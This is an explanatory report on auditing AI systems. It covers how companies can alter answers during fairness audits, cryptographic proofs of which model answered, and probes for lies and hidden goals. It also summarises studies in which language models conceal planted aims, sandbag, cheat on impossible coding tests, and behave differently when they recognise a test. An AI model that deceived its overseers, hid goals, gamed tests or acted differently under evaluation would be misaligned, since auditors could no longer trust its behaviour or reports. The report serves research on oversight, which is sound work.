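The expected number of mismatches must come from an independent source, such as a census. If the company supplies this number, it can pass off altered answers as ordinary noise. The method also fails if the company recognises the accounts that the auditor uses to pose as an ordinary user.

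Auditors would be harder to recognise if many organisations, such as hospitals and employers, sent queries from their normal work and pooled the counts. But some participants may secretly side with the company. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors of a language model that flagged toxic comments. The true gap between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims was −0.23, but two dishonest auditors could make the model look fair by inventing counts.

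Their defence collects the counts in rounds and gives less weight to anyone whose figures are inconsistent between rounds. With this defence, clearly unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. Models close to the fairness limit remained hard to judge. The scheme assumes that the company cannot tell audit queries from normal traffic.

### Secret check queries

An easier approach is to hide a few checks among the audit queries. The auditor first finds out how the real service answers certain queries, perhaps through an ordinary account, then includes them in the audit. If the audit interface answers one of them differently, the company has altered that answer.

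Suppose that the company alters *m* of *n* answers, and the auditor includes *k* checks. Each check has a chance *m*/*n* of falling among the altered answers. Let *q* be the chance that the company fails to recognise a check. Godinot and colleagues give the chance that at least one check exposes the company:

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

With 1,000 queries, 50 altered answers, 20 checks and *q* = 1, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the company recognises half of the checks, it falls to 40%. If it recognises them all, it is zero. The table assumes that it recognises none:

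| Altered answers in 1,000 | 20 checks | 60 checks | 300 checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 50 | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

If all *k* checks come back clean, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the company altered no more than about 3/*k* of the answers, a formula similar to the one for zero failures in the face recognition tests. After 60 clean checks, that limit is 5%, which is still enough to hide the gap in the loan example.

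The formula also assumes that an honest company never fails a check. That is reasonable for a model that always gives the same answer to the same query, provided nobody has updated it in the meantime. But many language models give varying answers to the same query, so an auditor would have to repeat each check and compare how often each answer appears.

Godinot and colleagues also designed a protocol that hides from the company which queries count towards the audit. The company and the auditor agree on a long list of queries, and the company fixes its answers to all of them in advance. The auditor then obtains the answers for a secret sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching records without revealing which ones. The company therefore has to make its answers to the whole list look fair.

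The researchers calculated what this would achieve on three datasets if a company wanted to hide half of its gap. The last two columns give the chance of detection with 50 checks.

| Dataset and groups | Altered answers, ordinary audit | Altered answers, hidden sample | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffending risk, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
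| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of altered answers rises about fourfold, but the list is twice as long as the sample, so their share only doubles. The figures are also for a cautious company that removes its entire gap to be fairly sure of passing. A company that accepted an even chance of failing could alter about half as many answers, which would cancel the improvement in detection. The auditor would then catch more companies through the fairness test itself.

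The protocol does little for very small groups, as the hate speech result shows. The company also knows the full list, so it can still treat everyone on it fairly and other users unfairly.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography can make it much harder for a company to show the auditor one model and users another. The company first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the model's parameters and a random number. Nobody can work out the parameters from the code, and the company cannot later find a different model that fits it.

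The company then attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, which proves that the committed model produces that answer from the given input without revealing anything else. Roughly, the company's software writes every step of the calculation as an equation in whole numbers, and the checker tests random combinations of these equations. If any step were false, the check would almost certainly fail.

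*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose model approves or denies claims. The insurer commits to the model, an auditor tests it, and each customer then receives a decision with a proof tied to the same commitment. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the idea to a bank that must prove to an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model.

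The company also needs to prove that its answers to users come from the committed model, or at least face a real chance that someone will demand proof. If only the auditor gets proofs, the company could use the committed model for audits and a different one for users.

### What the proofs cost

Proofs for large models have only recently become practical. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters.

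In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves answers from a model with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token (a word or part of a word). Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented another system the same month and compared it with FlashProve. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports FlashProve's overhead.

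| | Sable | FlashProve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | About 33 billion parameters | 401 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics processor | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens per second, in batches |
| Computing time compared with answering alone | 41 to 50 times | 70 to 95 times |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |
| Keeps the parameters secret | No | Yes |
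| What a proof covers | The whole reply, including random choices of words | By default, one token |

Sable suits models whose parameters are already public, because its proofs would leak a secret model's parameters after about 20,000 uses. FlashProve protects the parameters, but its default proof establishes only that one token was the model's most likely choice. It does not check tokens chosen by random sampling or detect when someone has cut a reply short. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) extends the approach to whole replies, although some of its faster settings rely on provisional security assumptions.

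At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving all 1,000 answers in an audit would cost about $64. Few companies would agree to prove every answer to every user, because that would multiply their computing bill by 40 or more. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes random spot checks. The company commits to a small record of each calculation when it replies. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, reveals its identity only after receiving the replies, and then demands proofs for some of them.

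The check query formula applies here too, with *q* close to 1 because the company has to reply before it knows which answers it must prove. If it used a different model for 5% of replies, proofs of 60 randomly chosen replies would expose the substitution 95% of the time. At Sable's price, those proofs would cost about $4.

### What the proofs leave open

A cryptographic proof that the right model answered does not show that the model performs well. Luck and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that scored over 99% on the auditor's test data but less than 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The cryptography worked as intended, but the company knew the test data before it committed to a model and could prepare its training data accordingly. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data did not reveal the problem. Six of nine published certification schemes were at least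 partly vulnerable.

The remedy is for the company to commit to its model before the auditor draws test data that the company has never seen. An auditor who returns a year later needs new data, since the company may have learned the old set during the previous audit.

The company must also serve the exact version of the model that it proves. Ordinary language models calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly between machines. Sable converts these calculations to whole-number arithmetic. For its main test model, the converted version's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions. In separate tests, two other converted models scored almost as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. An audit of the original model would not automatically apply to the converted version.

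These proofs cover the model's calculation but not the rest of the service. An insurer could give the model a wrong claim history or let an employee overrule its decisions. Every update also needs a new commitment, and last year's test results would not apply to the new version. A committed model may also contain a hidden fault, like the border camera that fails to detect anyone wearing a certain pattern. A valid proof would confirm only that the faulty model produced the answer.

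## An experiment on how much access, data and computing an auditor needs

Looking inside the model might also let auditors catch a company that alters its answers. Companies resist giving this access, mainly to protect trade secrets, and auditors disagree about whether they need it. In November 2026 three researchers tried to measure how much this access helps, and whether more queries or more computing power could replace it.

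### Five objections to black-box audits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, gave five reasons why auditors should not settle for queries and outputs:

1. An AI system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. Guesses tend to miss planted faults, such as the border camera's hidden pattern, and odd prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards.
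2. The auditor cannot test the parts of a system separately. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model is safe, or because a filter blocks the request before it reaches an unsafe model.
3. Results can mislead. They depend on which queries the auditor picks, and a system can pass a simple discrimination test despite biased reasoning. A developer who knows the test can also change the answers to it.
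4. Explanations drawn from outputs are unreliable. When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, its explanation often doesn't match the process that produced the answer.
5. A failed test says little about how to repair the system. The developer can train the model on the failed examples, but this may leave the cause in place.

With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use this to find inputs that make the model fail, which is much faster than trying inputs blindly. Briefly retraining the model can also reveal a harmful ability that earlier safety training only suppressed. White-box access can also help an auditor check whether a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples of its answers. If nobody can work out from the model's internal activations (the numbers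 it calculates on the way to an answer) whether a user is liberal or conservative, that is much stronger evidence that the chatbot does not tailor its answers this way.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documentation, including training data and internal test results, because it shows them where to look. They think companies can manage the risk of leaks by letting auditors work on site, as international nuclear inspectors already do, or through an interface that never releases the model's parameters.

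*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) repeats the first objection for the most advanced models and describes a useful middle level of access. An auditor who can see the probability the model gives to each word can calculate how likely a particular dangerous reply is. Without those probabilities, an auditor would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a reply that occurs once in 100,000 attempts.

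### A reply from a working auditor

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician, runs the auditing firm ORCAA and a nonprofit, OCEAN, which supply statistical evidence for lawsuits against large technology companies, according to SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O’Neil* (2026). She called all five objections wrong in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe, though she accepts the second, fourth and fifth as true and denies that they describe flaws.

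She thinks an auditor should decide whether a system is harming people and leave finding the cause to the engineers who will fix it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only fixable ones. She considers explanations of algorithms mostly nonsense, since even the programmers don't understand the algorithms.

She rejects the first objection because she uses all the historical data she can get instead of guessing at inputs. That data records how the system treated actual people. As for the third objection, she doesn't care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

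The two sides seem to have different systems in mind. O'Neil's approach suits a lender or hospital with years of recorded decisions. If those records prove that a model treats one group worse, studying its reasoning would seem to add little. But a new model has no such records, and old records cannot reveal a planted fault that nobody has triggered. O'Neil's approach also depends on getting the records from a willing client or through a regulator that can demand them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, few organisations give independent researchers this kind of data, because of privacy, secrecy and commercial interests.

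Her reply also doesn't address the possibility that a developer could alter a system's answers so that it consistently passes every discrimination test.

### Probes and level curves

In an earlier paper, Cen and Alur argued that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) examined how much anything beyond that minimum adds. They tested three audit tasks while varying access, data and computing power together.

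A neural network passes its input through layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The lists between the input and the output are the hidden layers' activations. At the lowest level of access in the study, the auditor gets only the model's answer. At the next level, it also gets the raw score behind a yes-or-no answer or, for a language model, a summary of the word probabilities. After that, it gets the activations one hidden layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

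The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe. A probe is a second model, usually a simple one, that estimates what the auditor wants to know from what the auditor can see. They trained each probe on cases where they knew the truth, then tested it on new ones. In this study, "data" means the number of queries or transcripts, and "computing power" means the number of parameters in the probe.

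They repeated this 64 times for every combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time. Then they drew level curves, which join combinations of resources that give equally good audits, just as contour lines on a map join places of equal height. If one curve passes through both "many queries, little access" and "few queries, much access", the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curves run parallel to the access axis, more access does not improve the audit.

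### More queries for fairness gaps

In the first task, the probe estimated the fairness gap between two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and rewarded or penalised the gap during training, so that the classifiers ranged from very fair to very unfair. Each estimate used 4 to 100 queries.

More access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Going from 4 to 100 queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. With 100 queries and a large probe, the answers alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

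This is what one would expect, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers. An auditor could even do without a probe and simply count approvals. If half the queries concern each group and about half of each group gets approved, the standard error of the estimated gap after *n* queries is roughly:

1/√*n*

That is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. The probes improved more slowly, probably because a probe trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers can predict a typical gap even from four queries. An auditor of one real lender has no such collection to learn from and would depend even more on data.

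The result supports O'Neil's approach, which would use years of records instead of 100 queries. But nobody manipulated the classifiers' answers in this task. If the company controls the answers, the impossibility result of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues applies, and extra queries do not help the auditor.

### More access for altered answers

The second task was to spot a dishonest developer. When the auditor asks about one applicant, this developer returns the model's genuine response to a similar applicant who gets the opposite decision. Goyal and colleagues picked substitutes for which the model was about equally confident, so that the raw score would not reveal the substitution. They trained 1,500 new classifiers for this task.

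With only the yes-or-no answer, the probes had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it still carries details of the applicant that later layers have discarded and that don't match the applicant in the query. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

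This supports Casper and colleagues' third objection, since a developer who knows the test can defeat an auditor who sees only answers. But even with internal access, the AUROC still averaged only about 0.69 across all probe sizes and all amounts of data (including a single query per classifier), which would be a weak basis for accusing a company of fraud.

The figures also depend on how sophisticated the cheating is. In a separate comparison, the researchers substituted the most similar applicant with the opposite decision, without matching the model's confidence. Those substitutes tended to be borderline cases with raw scores near zero, and an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the raw score alone.

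The black-box auditor in this test was also at an unusual disadvantage. Each classifier had learned a different random task, so the auditor could not tell what a sensible answer would be, whereas an auditor of real loans has some idea who ought to be approved. It also had no second source of answers, so it could not plant secret check queries. An auditor with the model's parameters could run the query again and compare the results, if those parameters belonged to the model that customers use, but the experiment did not test that level of access.

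### Lies by language models

The third task used four language models, each with 24 to 72 billion publicly available parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. In them, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and hidden instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

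The table gives the average AUROC for the largest probes.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, reply text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
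| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, using 100 transcripts with one hidden layer gave a higher score (0.92) than using 3,000 transcripts without a hidden layer (0.90). Using 3,000 transcripts with one hidden layer gave the highest score (0.98), and adding the other five layers made little difference.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that more data does not, on average, replace access. But the average depends heavily on Qwen. Without it, the two middle columns average 0.910 and 0.905, so more data is very slightly ahead. For Gemma, the two combinations lie on practically the same level curve, and for Mistral the larger set of transcripts does better. The 0.90 also depends on word probabilities, which a strict black-box auditor would not have. For all four models, 3,000 transcripts with only the reply text did worse than 100 with a hidden layer, although the difference for Gemma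 was only 0.005.

More computing power made little difference. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved the AUROC by at most 0.035 at any level of access, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the neural probes. Extracting the activations from all four models for the main test took 2.4 hours of GPU time in total.

This result appears to support Casper and colleagues, but the black-box auditor was again at a disadvantage. The researchers reduced each reply to a scrambled count of its words, which a probe can use to detect habits of phrasing but not to check facts. Every lie in these transcripts is a wrong answer to a simple factual question, so an auditor with an encyclopedia could catch nearly all of them from the text alone, without any training transcripts. Access to hidden layers would be more useful for detecting lies that nobody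 can check against the facts.

### Lies of a new kind

An auditor will rarely know in advance what kind of lie to look for. Goyal and colleagues therefore tested whether the probes they had trained on instructed lies could detect other kinds without retraining. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

If the scores of lies and of honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 5% of honest replies, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 would catch about 95% of lies, and one with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 15%. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, the weaker probe would raise about 510 alarms, about 15 of which would be for actual lies.

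The next table compares the least and the most access for each new kind of lie, at 3,000 transcripts. Not every model produced usable examples of every kind.

| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 0.63 to 0.87 | – |
| Picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.41 to 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.53 to 0.74 | – |
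| Describes itself falsely, for example as selfish | 0.73 to 0.81 | – | – | 0.65 to 0.79 |

Full access was better than text alone in every case, but it was not always the best level of access. For wrong answers to dangerous questions, probes that used only the text and word probabilities reached 0.57 on Llama and 0.56 on Mistral, and adding the hidden layers brought both down to chance. Qwen's 0.87 also needs qualifying, because its AUROC was only 0.62 among replies that all deny knowledge, some honestly and some not.

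More data could also hurt. With full access, the average on new kinds of lie fell from 0.70 with 100 to 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000. The probes were probably learning something specific to the training lies, perhaps how a model behaves when instructed to deceive. Llama's probes carried over best to false self-descriptions, where some of the hidden instructions also told the model to lie.

Training on more varied lies may solve part of this problem. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts of 28 different types. In one test, a model kept giving the same answer to an exam question until a hint led it to switch. The probe had to tell whether the new answer contradicted the model's earlier belief, which the text did not reveal. The best probes were almost perfect on all but the smallest models. In another test, eight specially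 trained models denied having a hidden goal. The AUROC was above 0.90 for five of them and 0.63 for the worst.

These results qualify the fall to 0.67, but they do not establish how much access an auditor needs. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". For the hidden goals, this method did about as well as the probes (a median of 0.91 for both) without requiring access to the model's hidden layers.

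The results in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) are less encouraging. A detector almost perfectly separated lies a model was told to tell from truthful replies, but it flagged only 9% of a smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a larger one's. The paper notes that these spontaneous lies were subtle, so the detector may not be broken. Still, an auditor would mostly want to find spontaneous lies, because a company is unlikely to tell its model to lie during an audit.

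### What the auditor knew in advance

All three tasks relied on researchers already knowing the right answers, because they had trained the unfair classifiers, swapped the applicants and chosen transcripts with reliable labels. A real auditor would need labeled examples like these to train a probe, and separate ones to test it. Nobody has a reliable set of examples for a model that deceives people strategically, to serve its own ends. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers therefore cannot yet test whether any detector works on strategic deception, and that a company would need proof that one works before taking a step as costly as pausing a product.

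The classifiers in the first two tasks were also tiny. Each took five numbers as input and had 865 parameters, while the largest probes for fairness gaps had about 200,000. An auditor of a modern language model would be in the opposite position, with a probe far smaller than the model. The language models in the third task were more realistic, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' largest Qwen model had more than five times as many parameters as any of them. The level curves show the best of 64 runs on the test data, a choice no real auditor could make, so they flatter every combination somewhat. (The tables here use averages.)

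The experiment left out most of the methods that Casper and colleagues want. The simulated auditors could not retrain a model, search systematically for inputs that make it fail, or read its training records. No task included a rare planted fault, so the experiment did not test their first objection. Internal access also does not guarantee better results with today's tools. *AuditBench* (2026) compared tools for finding hidden behaviours in language models, and the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones.

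The study suggests that, for lie detection at least, an auditor could ask for the activations of the last hidden layer instead of the whole model, since most of the benefit came from that layer. A company worried about leaks might offer to run the auditor's probe on its own servers and return only the scores. But then the company would again control the answers, and the auditor would need proof that the scores came from the right model.

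## Searching language models for hidden goals

The lie-detection probes were trained on labelled examples to detect something specific, but auditors sometimes have to search without knowing what to look for. A developer, a rogue employee or a mistake in training could give a language model an undisclosed aim, such as favouring one country's interests. To test whether auditors could find such an aim, researchers have planted aims in models and asked other people, and later other models, to look for them.

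### Four teams and one hidden aim

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They planted the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. These scores are an imperfect substitute for human judgement, since a reward model might, for example, overrate long answers. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about such flaws, then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited flaws described only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim. The researchers then trained it to conceal this aim.

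Four teams that knew nothing about the aim or the training then examined the model. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send queries and read outputs, did not.

The failure of the team with the least access is weak evidence for Casper and colleagues' case against black-box audits. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams failed by bad luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be that team. The teams also had different members. The failure shows that capable people can miss a hidden aim when they see only outputs, but not that nobody could have found it that way. Because the winning teams had both the parameters and the training data, the exercise also can't show how much each helped.

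A second exercise supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance on a test. According to *AuditBench*, black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

### How the methods work

An auditor with documentary access can search the training data for odd recurring themes. This works well for planted aims. AuditBench planted some behaviours with 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, and an auditor with those files could probably have named the behaviour after reading a few dozen. But a model might pick up an aim that no document describes, for instance because a grading error kept rewarding it, and the auditor would then have no description to find.

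Interviewing the model takes fewer resources. Direct questions often fail, so auditors change the format of the conversation. They can write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue, or have it write the user's next message instead of its own. One AuditBench model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had to write the user's messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the favouritism. These techniques count as black-box methods because the auditor sees only text, but they require control over the raw text the model receives, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer.

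Sparse autoencoders are a way to read a model's activations, such as the list *h* that one layer produces at a given token. Reading its numbers one at a time is of little use, because a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the list from a large stock of fixed patterns, called features:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

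Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern at this token. Training penalises errors in rebuilding the list and also limits how many patterns are active at once, so almost every *f* is zero for any one token. Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature after reading the passages where it is strongest. If a feature is strong on passages about tariffs and import quotas, they might label it "trade policy". The label is a guess based on examples, and any part of the list that the features fail to rebuild remains unexplained.

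That unexplained remainder can be useful. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a method that subtracts what reference features can explain and searches what is left. The researchers planted three aims in each of two models, including promoting an invented brand of dessert. Suppressing the features they found eliminated the planted behaviour. However, they had trained the autoencoder on conversations in which the model was already promoting the dessert. An auditor who has such conversations has already mostly solved the problem, so the method is better at locating a known behaviour inside a model than at discovering an unknown one.

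### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. For AuditBench, researchers replaced the people with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These ranged from obvious ones, such as constant flattery, to subtle ones, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions for each behaviour by planting it with either documents or example conversations, then giving the model either weaker or stronger training not to confess.

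The agent could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses. The researchers ran it 16 times with each combination of model and tool, so each overall rate below should be based on 896 runs.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
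| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the auditor began, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of 50 test conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools helped only with the easiest models, those with planted documents and the weaker training against confession. On these models, the agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs on average with a white-box tool and 40.2% without one. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

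The 58% figure also depends heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Having the model continue raw text worked in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, presumably because the task resembles their training. On the hardest group, which was trained on example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. An auditor would not know which group a commercial model resembled.

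A run counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right. Suppose that an agent finds a behaviour in only one run in 16, as happened with plain chat for one model that was quietly biased against AI regulation. Sixteen runs would then include at least one success 64% of the time:

1 − (15/16)^16 = 0.64

But the auditor would then have 160 guesses, nearly all of them wrong. The list could still be useful, because testing a specific guess is much easier than thinking of it. However, every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior to find, so the success rates do not measure how often such an agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

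### Why good tools did not make good auditors

Several tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. AuditBench calls this the "tool-to-agent gap" and attributes it partly to the agent leaving tools unused. The agent never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Other tools distracted the agent. Altering a model's activations to make it more honest often led it to report faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model roughly a third as often as without them, and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

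The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might use the same tools better. The researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. The absolute success rates are therefore probably out of date, but it is unclear whether a stronger agent would do better with white-box tools than with the others.

### Every number visible, and still opaque

An auditor with white-box access to one of these models can inspect all 70 billion of its parameters and trace the arithmetic behind any answer, but none of the parameters is labelled with a goal. The model is still opaque, because nobody can fully interpret its workings even though they aren't hidden.

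In AuditBench, some models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong clue. But the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating.

White-box tools can also miss a hidden goal when auditors use the wrong questions to test for it. None of the five tools helped find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Three of them relied on readings from 50 general questions, which probably did not elicit the favouritism.

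Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped. For the model biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16 by drawing attention to features about governance and criticism of government. But two of the black-box methods with a helper model succeeded in 15.

Planted goals may also be easier to find than others. The researchers warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves more detectable traces than a behaviour that develops gradually. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, writing in a personal capacity, thinks auditors can usually find hidden goals today if someone designed them and the model is aware of them, but that we may be "playing on easy-mode". *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone acts to preserve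 them.

### The same audit with different settings

Automated auditors are attractive for periodic audits because a company could run one after every update. But the results are comparable only if the auditor measures the same thing each time. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for Petri, in which one model invents a scenario, a second responds to it and other models score the response. In one test, the auditor tried to get a coding agent to cheat on impossible tasks, and three judges scored the cheating from 1 to 10.

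Giving the auditor real software code for inspiration reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another, although other researchers had recommended this to make tests more realistic. Giving it records of the target's behaviour on a similar test raised the scores for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of the increase also appeared when the auditor got only a short summary of the similar test, without the records. The auditor seems to have benefited mainly from being told what kind of cheating to look for.

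These averages come from about 20 runs each, and the effect was not consistent for the other two behaviours in the study. Even so, a drop from 4.8 to 1.3 between two yearly audits could result from a safer model or just from a different folder of code. An auditor who changes the settings should run both the old and new settings on the current model, so that readers can see how much of the difference comes from that change.

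The provider of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the auditor models, also blocked some of its work as a possible cybersecurity risk, and Slater and colleagues had to exclude those results. An auditor who relies on a commercial model therefore depends on its maker's permission, which is awkward if that maker is also the company under audit.

### When the model recognises a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models are now fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), leading models distinguished records of the two much better than chance, and even the four open models reached AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.81.

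In December 2026, UK AISI published results from its pre-release tests of new models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

If a model completes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving, its true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Suppose, however, that the model identifies 960 of those runs as possible tests and always behaves well when it does so. Only the other 40 runs show how it behaves when it does not identify a possible test, and the limit on its rate of misbehaviour in those conditions is 3/40, or 7.5%. This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same way regardless.

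Counting how often a model mentions tests may also miss cases where it recognises a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that test prompts could be distinguished from ordinary ones by the activations of six open models, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign that the model recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which replies did. The signal may partly reflect style, since school maths problems look different from ordinary chat. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model talked about being tested so often.

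### Does recognising a test change the result?

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which one line was added to a coding task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and compared the models in only one environment.

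*SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, found a smaller difference. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other runs. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an obvious hazard could make a scenario both easier to recognise as a test and easier to handle safely.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially, and a false purpose shifted them substantially the other way. A company has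 an obvious interest in finding that tests make its models look worse than they are. But if the result holds, auditors should examine how a model interprets a test's purpose, as well as whether it recognises that it is being tested.

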